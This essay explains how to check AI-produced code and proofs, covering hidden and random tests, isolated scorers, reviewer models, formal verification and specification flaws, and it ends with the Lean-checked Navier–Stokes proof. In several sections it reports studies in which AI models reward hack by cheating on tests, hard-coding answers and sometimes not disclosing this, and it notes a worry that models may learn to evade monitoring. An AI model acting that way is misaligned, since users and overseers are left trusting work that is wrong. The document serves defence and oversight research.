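A test that draws new random inputs each time can be reused, because a producer cannot store the answers to inputs that nobody has chosen yet. Suppose a bill-splitter has memorised the treasurer's examples and is wrong on 20% of all other bills. The chance that it gets 20 random bills right is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Drawing new bills for each test also meets one condition for the rule of three, that the producer did not know the test cases.

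Random inputs need an oracle that works for any input, such as the treasurer's rule about cents. They also tend to miss rare faults. By the rule of three, 100 passes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

A third defence is to isolate the scorer, the software that runs the tests and records the result, so that the producer cannot alter it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a setup with two scorers. The agent can read the first while it works, and in some runs can edit it. The second separately recalculates the result on data the agent cannot reach.

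Isolation can also keep known answers away from the producer. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, tested models on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% in the standard setting to 82.0% in a stricter one. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but it also reports that its own model had the largest gap in the study on SWE-bench Pro.

Isolation does not stop a producer from trying to find the answer. In Gui's experiment, nearly every model looked for the answer even though it could not leak. Isolation also does not make a weak test stronger. GenProg never tampered with its scorer, but it still produced patches that deleted features.

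Stricter instructions take almost no effort to add. On the small *ImpossibleBench* problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording only cut it from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and ask for human help worked better on those tasks. It lowered the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

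Instructions against cheating can also reveal ability that cheating had hidden. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gave models 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 78 of 210 passes involved cheating. Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only eight of them honestly. With a prompt designed to discourage cheating, it passed 20, all honestly. The same prompt did not change how often Opus 4.6 tried to cheat. Phan and colleagues found that reminders helped many agents but were unreliable, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

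Ozer and Nti also told the models that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Kimi K3 then cheated in 26 of 60 episodes instead of 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The rates for DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed, and the overall effect was not statistically significant in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons.

The last defence is to have a second model review the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models that reviewed the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older versions of the program.

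If such a reviewer catches 60% of the false passes and never rejects correct work, f falls from 50% to 20%. With c at 30%, the formula gives an increase from 46% to 68% in the share of accepted programs that are correct, which still leaves about one in three wrong.

A reviewer also needs checking. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector that collects several independent verdicts from GPT-5 on each solution and takes the majority. It flagged about 30% of the solutions as hacks, but its developers had to check hundreds of its findings by hand to tune it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods of measuring gaming underdeveloped, partly because they so often rely on models to review the work afterwards.

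### What someone who cannot program could set up

The treasurer could use hidden and random tests without help. Before asking for the function, she can work out ten bills on paper and keep five of them to herself. If the function fails one of those five, she should ask for a general fix without revealing the bill, and write a new one for the next round. For random tests, she can pick amounts and party sizes from old receipts, type them in and add up the shares.

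She can also paste in a sentence like Ozer and Nti's, telling the AI system that if a test contradicts her description, it should leave the test failing and tell her. This needs no technical knowledge, but she has to accept an honest report of failure. If she keeps demanding that everything pass, she applies the kind of pressure that *Chasing the Public Score* studied.

She can easily ask a second AI system about the function, but its answers are hard to assess. If it replies that the function "special-cases certain inputs", she can't tell whether that is true. She can instead ask it for a bill that the function gets wrong and then calculate that bill herself. This protects her from false alarms, but not from faults that the second system misses.

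Isolation is the hardest for her to arrange. If she types in her own tests from paper, the AI system can't read or change them. But if it works on her computer and can open her files, she would have to know what it can reach and how to restrict its access, which takes technical skill.

### Who notices when nobody reads the work

People or other AI systems found much of the gaming described above by examining more than the test result. Qi and colleagues analysed GenProg's patches, METR looked for cheating in its runs, and Ozer and Nti compared the models' reasoning with their reports. A user who sees only the result can't tell an honest pass from a gamed one.

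Even reading the work may not reveal that it is wrong if the reader isn't looking for errors. Before Qi and colleagues published their analysis, other researchers had studied how easy GenProg's patches were for programmers to maintain. The programmers did as well with them as with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no indication that the programmers had noticed that the patches were wrong. Code may be easier to maintain once a feature has been deleted from it.

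The user may not discover that something is missing until she needs a part that nobody tested. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had two coding agents rebuild a data table from one web framework in another. They conclude that such agents deliver what people check rather than what people requested. If the treasurer tests only the amounts, she may not learn that the receipts are missing until a member asks for one.

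Until then she depends on what the producer tells her. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in most of the episodes in which it cheated, so she could have caught the cheating in those episodes by reading the reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR writes that it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

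## Software proved correct, and the specification it was proved against

A producer can fit a program to its tests because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. With a formal proof, the producer shows that the program meets its specification on every input, and a proof checker verifies each step. Someone who relies on the result doesn't have to read the program or the proof, but still has to know what the specification requires, because the proof shows only that the program meets it.

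### How a proof checker works

A proof checker works on statements in a formal language, which has rules exact enough for a computer to apply. In Lean, a widely used formal language, people write both programs and theorems about those programs. A theorem might be that a certain program sorts every list of numbers in ascending order. Its proof is a series of small steps, each applying a rule of logic to a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and most proofs need at most three of them.

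People and AI systems usually write short commands, which Lean expands into a full proof. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, then checks each step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough for people to audit completely. If the AI system or the software that expands the commands makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust either of them. A mistake in the kernel itself could let a false proof through, so programmers have written independent versions that check the same proofs.

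Lean's kernel does not protect a user from a false axiom or a deliberate gap. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` for a missing proof, but gives a warning. A user can list every axiom behind a theorem, and any `sorry` will appear there.

Two other systems, Dafny and Verus, leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which looks for a proof using hints from the programmer. This saves work, but the user has to trust the solver and the software that translates the program for it, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

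### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the treasurer wants a program that sorts the club's payments from smallest to largest, and she specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. In slightly simplified Lean, her specification and a program that meets it look like this:

```
def Ascending (ys : List Nat) :=
  ∀ i j, i < j → j < length ys → ys[i] ≤ ys[j]

def sort (xs : List Nat) := []

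theorem sort_ascending : ∀ xs, Ascending (sort xs)
```

The first definition means that for all positions i and j, if i comes before j and j is inside the list, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. A proof of the theorem takes five steps:

1. Take any list `xs`, and any positions i and j with i < j and j < length (sort `xs`).
2. By the definition of `sort`, the output is the empty list.
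3. The empty list has length 0, so j < 0.
4. By an earlier theorem, no natural number is less than 0, so step 3 is a contradiction.
5. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the number at i is no larger than the number at j.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the kernel accepts it. The fault is in the specification, as in Lahiri's example of a program that finds the elements common to two lists.

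The obvious fix, also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, can be read in two ways that differ when a number occurs twice. The table shows four programs sorting payments of $20, $5 and $20.

| Program | Output | Ascending? | Same numbers appear? | Each appears equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | (nothing) | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts and drops repeats | 5, 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
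| Returns the input unchanged | 20, 5, 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts correctly | 5, 20, 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a specification for sorting numbers requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each number as often as the input does, only one output satisfies it for any given list, so no wrong answer can pass.

The treasurer could notice these gaps without knowing how to write a sorting program. To catch the empty list, she would have to think of such an odd output and know that a rule about every pair of items holds automatically when there are no pairs. To catch the dropped payment, she would need to see that `x ∈ xs ↔ x ∈ sort xs` only compares which numbers appear, while `count x xs = count x (sort xs)` compares how many times each one appears.

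The repaired specification still sets no limit on running time. A program that tried every ordering until it found an ascending one would satisfy it, but 20 payments have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and trying them all would take 77 years at a billion per second. If each payment also had a member's name attached, the specification would need another rule to keep each name with its payment.

### An operating system's core and a compiler

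Researchers have proved much larger programs correct. The best known is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, including the research and new tools.

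The theorem is that seL4's C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes, which rules out crashes and unsafe operations. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, summed up the result as "0 bugs", with the footnote "conditions apply". A 2010 article with the same title, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, lists the conditions: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the system must all be correct. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes their proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C.

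Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, report about 460 bugs found during the verification, of which only 160 were in the C code. The other 300 were presumably in the design and the specification, which the verification also covered. Trying to prove a program correct can therefore expose a bad specification, because a proof often fails when the specification contradicts itself or the program. But a specification that is too weak, like the one in the sorting example, makes the proof easier, so the proof may not expose it.

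CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into processor instructions, and it comes with a proof that its translation preserves what the source program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers using Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They gave the same programs to several compilers, and if the translated programs gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

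CompCert also mistranslated some programs, but the errors came from parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end, which reads in the C code. Csmith had found bugs in the middle part of all the other compilers, where most of the work of improving a program happens, but none in that part of CompCert. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who call this result "striking". By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not make CompCert's development version mistranslate anything.

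### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The evidence is less reassuring for distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when some of them crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it under network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

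| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Layer between the verified code and its surroundings | 11 | The server assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |
| The protocols by which the computers agree | 0 | – |

The protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for such bugs in the verified systems. So the proofs served their purpose, and false assumptions about networks, disks and memory caused nearly all the damage. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang.

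One of these crashes happened in code generated from a verified program. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that listed the missing requests ran out of stack space. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

The more serious of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a request to pay $20 could be carried out as two payments. IronFleet's server ignored duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the guarantee part of the property they set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. A user who knew only that the system was "verified"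 would probably have expected it to handle duplicates.

The tool bug in the table shows how a false pass can occur even with a good specification. IronFleet's build software read the verifier's messages to see if a program had passed. It stopped reading after a message that reported no errors, so it missed the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it would accept any program, correct or not.

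Fonseca and colleagues suggest two ways to test a specification. One is a form of mutation testing, which plants faults in the program to see if the proof still succeeds. They randomly changed three of IronFleet's functions. Finding a version that ignored the duplicate check but still verified took 18 attempts on average for one function and 8,015 for another. The other is to prove something absurd from the specification. They proved that a counter built on IronFleet's specification could reach any value after a single operation. Someone who could not read the specification could still see that a counter should not do that.

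The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to show how common each kind is. Still, the pattern matches CompCert's, where the faults were in parts the proof did not cover.

### AI systems that write programs and proofs

Proving one microkernel correct took 25 person-years, and few projects could put that much work into a proof. AI systems may change this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" for a task in which a model is given a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on some of them. The programs are short, typically under 100 lines.

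| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages between attempts. With ordinary tests, retrying raises the chance that a wrong program passes by luck. Retrying does not create this risk with a proof checker, because a program that violates the specification has no valid proof.

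The low figure for Lean probably reflects models' training, which was mostly on mathematics rather than proofs about programs. All nine models date from 2025, and progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which models only add proof hints to an existing program, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in this study. In February 2026, de Moura reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved a central property of it with little human guidance.

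Models could also try to get around the proof checker by inserting `sorry` or a Dafny command that switches checking off, or by replacing a requirement with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked changes to the specification and searched every answer for such tricks. They also read a random sample of successful answers by hand and found no other cheating.

In the sample, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from one formal language to another. So in about a quarter of these successes, the checker had certified something other than the original task. Models had made the translations, and a model had also compared each one with its source to catch attempts to make the task trivial, but this comparison clearly missed some errors. In some cases, the people who wrote the original specification had left something out.

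Other researchers have models write the specification as well. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) asks for the specification, the program and the proof together, starting from a description in ordinary language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists another such benchmark, VERINA. The proof then doesn't show that the specification matches the description. In CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. This check is strict, but it works only if an expert has already written a correct specification, so it isn't available to someone with a new request.

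### Should proof become the norm?

De Moura argues that it should, because AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. He writes that tests give confidence but not the guarantee that a proof provides. He mentions that a C compiler written by AI agents in two weeks included fixed values that made its tests pass. He says "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. As Lean's creator, he has an interest in the question, but others make a similar case. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, proposes using AI to make formal verification far faster and more widely applicable.

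The main theorem in his zlib example is that compressing any data of less than one gibibyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data, at every compression level. No test suite could establish this. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem alone also does not ensure that other programs can read the compressed files, because the compressor and decompressor could share a mistake about the format. Claude's version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is evidence that other programs can read its files. The size limit has no practical purpose, and Claude chose it because it was enough to complete the proof.

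A producer can't game the proof, but a wrong program can still pass if the specification is weak. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names the difficulty of specifying goals as one of the two main obstacles to AI-written programs, and calls requirements engineering one of the toughest parts of the field. A seminar report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues says that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct, or how to check that it reflects what a user wants.

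De Moura expects specification to become the core of an engineer's work. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For the bill-splitter, the slow program could deal out the bill one cent at a time around the table. With $100 and three diners, the first would get 3,334 cents and the others 3,333 each. An AI system could then write a version that uses division and prove that the two programs always give the same result. The treasurer can judge the dealing rule without knowing how to program, but someone still has to check that the slow program follows it.

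De Moura describes an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker could work out the key by timing it. A proof would catch this if the specification required the running time to be independent of the key, but only someone who already knows about such attacks would think to include that requirement.

### Can people read a formal specification?

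De Moura also argues that formal specifications make a system's requirements explicit, so others can audit them. This assumes people can tell what a specification allows.

Most of the evidence concerns temporal logic, which describes how things must happen over time. In this notation, `F(p)` means that p is true at some moment and `G(p)` that p is always true. Suppose a robot starts at its home base and must fetch a flag and bring it back. A specification might be:

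`F(at_flag) ∧ F(at_home)`

This specification is subtly wrong because the robot starts at home, which satisfies the second half immediately. It can then go to the flag and stay there. The correct version is `F(at_flag ∧ F(at_home))`, which requires the robot to be home at some point after reaching the flag.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people using a simple game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 maps, each with a specification for the robots' movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. No specification had more than 49 symbols.

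Most of the errors were dangerous ones. Participants usually recognized when a specification guaranteed a win, but usually missed when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop after finding one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English did not improve scores significantly, though participants preferred it. This is only partial evidence against plain language as a solution, since an AI system could also explain what a specification permits, for example that the robot is allowed to stay at the flag.

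People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of experience predicted correct reading better than type of training did.

In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more active method would help. All 55 participants received videos, written tutorials and practice questions. Some then had to draw example routes before giving each answer: three winning routes to call a specification safe, or one losing route to call it unsafe. One of these groups also got feedback from software on whether their routes met the specification. People who drew routes scored 66% without this feedback and 67% with it, while those who drew none scored 62%. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could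 have missed a modest benefit. The scores look better than the earlier 45% mainly because there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%.

Writing specifications appears to be harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who had already learned linear temporal logic, a close relative of the logic in the flag game. They began the study after attending a talk in which a roboticist introducing the logic made a mistake that neither he nor his audience noticed.

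| Group | Wrong when turning formulas into English | Wrong when turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", which is written `G`. For instance, the rule that green must be on whenever red is on should be `G(Red → Green)`. Without the `G`, the rule applies only at the first moment, so a control panel that failed later would still satisfy it. The readers in this study did much better than those in the flag game, but they had training, the formulas were short, and they only had to restate a formula, not work out everything it would allow.

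Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification, or having them choose among several specifications. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system in which the user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and answers questions in ordinary language when she can. As with TiCoder, each label eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it, even if there are millions at the start. For example, she might reject a run in which the robot leaves home, reaches the flag and stays there. This eliminates the faulty formula that allowed the run, and she doesn't have to read it. But labeling can't add a limit on how close the robot may come to a person if none of the candidates includes one.

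## Navier–Stokes: a checked proof and the question of what it proves

A theorem's formal statement in Lean serves the same purpose as a program's specification, and people have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, with a 166-page written proof and a Lean proof that anyone could run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, although they had hardly had time to read the written argument.

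### The problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a singularity would show that the equations can stop describing a fluid. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out the motion, but nobody knew whether it always prevents singularities in three dimensions.

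In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Claim | Space | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever | Endless | None |
| B | The same as A | Repeating | None |
| C | For some smooth start and smooth force, no flow stays smooth forever | Endless | Smooth |
| D | The same as C | Repeating | Smooth |

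OpenAI's result proves C and D. Its fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force then acts on it. Proving C does not disprove A, because a fluid might always stay smooth with no external force and still develop a singularity under the right one. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a preprint from later that month, therefore describes A and B as still open.

C is hard to prove because the force must be smooth. OpenAI's written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, explains that one can put any incompressible flow into the equations and calculate the force it would need. If the flow's speed becomes infinite, that force normally becomes infinite too. The difficulty is finding such a flow in which the enormous terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

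OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards as it becomes thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its speed grows roughly like 1/τ^(1/2). Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the vortex becomes about ten times smaller and ten times faster. Its volume falls by a factor of about 1,000. Its energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it falls by a factor of about ten. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

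### 88 hours and 17 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September it set groups of AI agents running an unreleased model to work on several famous problems. It gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

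GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it through the checker. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) points out that writing such formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced related results hours earlier. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from that work. Both teams relied heavily on methods developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

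Lean checks only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement differs from the problem people care about, Lean may certify the wrong theorem. If the written argument differs from the formal proof, the theorem may be true even though the paper's explanation of it contains a mistake.

### A formal statement with an empty region

An earlier claim shows how a formal statement can fail to match the problem. David Budden, an entrepreneur once associated with DeepMind, had claimed he could prove in Lean that the equations always behave well. Users of the Lean forum discussed this in January 2026 in a thread called *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026). One of them, Jason Rute, concluded that Budden had never had anything close to a working proof. But the users could still examine the formal statement Budden had named, which came from a public collection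 called LeanDojo, and they did.

Budden had not written the statement himself. It described a solution by listing its parts, one of which was the region of space where the equations had to hold. Simplified, two of its lines amounted to this:

```
domain   : Set Space := everywhere
equation : ∀ x ∈ domain, NavierStokesHoldsAt x
```

Whoever wrote the first line apparently meant it to fix the region as all of space. In Lean, though, `:= everywhere` only sets a default, and anyone who uses the definition can replace it with an empty region. The second line then holds automatically because there are no points to check, so any velocities count as a solution. In this file, a flow broke down only if no other solution lasted longer. An empty region always allowed a longer solution, so no flow could ever break down under this definition.

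Tomas Skrivan had already noticed another fault while reading the file on his phone. The file recorded how long a solution lasts as an ordinary number, but required that number to equal infinity for a solution to last forever. No ordinary number equals infinity, so this implied that no solution lasts forever, even for a still fluid that nothing disturbs. Mirek Olšák turned both faults into Lean proofs and, less than four hours after Skrivan's first message about the file, posted a complete "solution" to the Navier–Stokes problem as a joke.

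To spot the empty region, a reader had to know that Lean's default values can be replaced, that a rule about every point in an empty region always holds, and that the real problem concerns all of space. The reader did not need to know fluid dynamics, and Olšák said he knew little about it. He warned that they had found these flaws before looking at the deeper mathematics.

The next day Skrivan posted a replacement of about 30 lines. This draft also has a gap, which none of the replies mentions. The fluid in the problem is incompressible, so as much fluid must flow into any small region as flows out of it. The draft imposes this condition at all later times but not on the starting flow. Someone could choose a starting flow in which fluid streams outwards from a point in all directions. No smooth incompressible flow can begin that way, so it would be easy to prove that no smooth solution exists.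 A reader would need some vector calculus to notice this, but not much Lean.

The official formulation requires the initial flow to be incompressible. Skrivan soon consulted it, said he would write out all four of its statements exactly, and submitted the result to a collection of formal conjectures run by Google DeepMind. Yaël Dillies, one of the experts who review submissions, told the forum that he had approved wrong statements the week before.

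### A written proof and a Lean proof that differ

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the closest matching Lean theorems. They told GPT-6 Astra they were concerned about a faulty translation and asked it to point out differences. They also checked the differences by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

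One difference is in Lemma 8.6, a step in the part of the proof that cancels the infinite force. The lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F, in which F is known and N measures how fast φ changes in a fixed direction. It limits how sharply the solution φ can vary, given limits on F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to the m-th. The two versions are then:

- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
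- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version needs a bound on one more derivative of F, so it is the weaker result.

The paper's argument for four extra derivatives is short:

1. Split F into waves of different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 derivatives of limited size, the waves at frequency k have a size of at most about 1/k^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another k^m. This leaves at most about 1/k³.
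3. F varies in two directions, so the number of waves near frequency k is proportional to k. Together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k².
4. The sum of 1/k² over all frequencies is finite, so φ and its first m derivatives are limited in size.

GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof uses a fifth derivative, which makes the sum converge faster. The paper's version appears to be correct, so this mismatch is not evidence of an error in it. The extra derivative is a minor requirement here, because F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues found the same change in other Lean theorems and concluded that OpenAI's Lean code "often has stronger conditions" on derivatives than the paper.

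They found a larger difference in the part that shows the flow is unique. OpenAI needs this part because C is the claim that no smooth solution exists, so the proof has to rule out another flow that has the same start and force but stays smooth. The paper does this by showing that any two solutions with that start and force must be equal. One step uses a textbook theorem to limit the effect of the pressure. The Lean proof reaches a different limit without that theorem, so Lean has confirmed that the flow is unique without checking the paper's argument for this step.

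In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. This confirmed that the theorem was true, but not that the argument they had supplied was valid.

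Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means that mathematicians have to check the written proof as they would any other. OpenAI had described the Lean code as formalising the "results presented in" the paper, which readers could easily take to include the paper's lemmas.

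Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean. Before translating a text about "the smallest number such that…", for instance, the system would have to know whether such a number exists, and no program can determine this in every case. Their proof doesn't show that a particular paper, such as OpenAI's, can't be translated correctly.

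### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Someone who only wants to know whether Lean has certified the right theorem can skip nearly all of the proof. She needs to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and to list the axioms the proof uses.

One command lists the axioms a proof uses. The list shows any use of `sorry` or of `native_decide`, a shortcut that makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Elliot Glazer, who had coached Budden in using Lean, called `native_decide` "a yellow flag rather than a red flag".

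The axiom list doesn't show assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. The Lean library that accompanies *The Positive Defect Problem* contains theorems about sequences and functions of time, and the Navier–Stokes equations come in only as assumptions about those sequences and functions. The preprint states this, but a reader who looked only at the axioms could mistake the library for a proof about fluids.

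The definitions need more care, because Lean often supplies a default value where ordinary mathematics has none. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of the smallest number in an empty set, which is 0 in Lean. Integrals work similarly, so a flow with infinite energy would have an energy of 0 in Lean. Skrivan's draft guards against this with a separate line requiring the energy integral to exist. Without that line, someone might have "proved" statement A with flows whose energy was infinite.

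The statement is easier to read for someone who knows which kinds of mistake would help the producer. Statement C claims both that something exists and that nothing of some kind exists. The first kind of claim is too easy to prove if a condition is missing or too loose, and the second is too easy to prove if a definition is so strict that nothing could satisfy it.

| Part of statement C | Mistake that would make it easy to prove |
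|---|---|
| The fluid has viscosity | Allowing zero viscosity, so that a solution of the simpler problem counts |
| There is a smooth force | Allowing any force, so that one can calculate it from a flow that blows up |
| There is a smooth, incompressible starting flow | Allowing a start that no incompressible flow can have |
| No smooth solution lasts forever | Defining "solution" so that nothing qualifies, as in the LeanDojo file |

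The starting flow could hardly have caused trouble in OpenAI's theorem, since a fluid at rest is incompressible.

This is far less work than checking the proof. Skrivan's draft fits on a page and takes ideas such as "derivative" and "integral" from Mathlib, a shared library that many people have used and examined. At a rough estimate, someone who reads Lean and knows differential equations would need one or two days for a statement like this, or longer if a project has many definitions of its own. The flaws in the LeanDojo file took only an evening to find, but becoming confident that there are none takes longer.

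Two people can also divide the work. Skrivan knew the mathematics well enough to judge what the statement should contain, and Olšák was quick to turn suspicions into Lean proofs.

Someone with neither skill could run the axiom check and ask an AI system to explain the statement in ordinary language, but couldn't rely on the explanation. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for accuracy. For one book, Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who could not find a single translated statement without a fatal error. Newer models may do better.

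She could get more help by asking the AI system to prove something absurd from the definitions, as Fonseca and colleagues did with their counter. If Lean accepts a proof that a still, undisturbed fluid has no lasting smooth solution, she can tell something is wrong without reading any code. Eric Wieser similarly suggested on the forum stating known results alongside the open problem. An AI system would probably prove those first and expose bad definitions on the way. But failing to find an absurd result doesn't prove the definitions are right.

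Rute expected the Lean community to quickly examine any claimed proof of a Millennium problem, so he was not worried about a false one. He worried more about small theorems that nobody would bother to check. Most verified software carries the same risk, because its specifications get much less attention than a million-dollar problem.

### Where acceptance stands

Mathematicians have largely treated OpenAI's theorem as established. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

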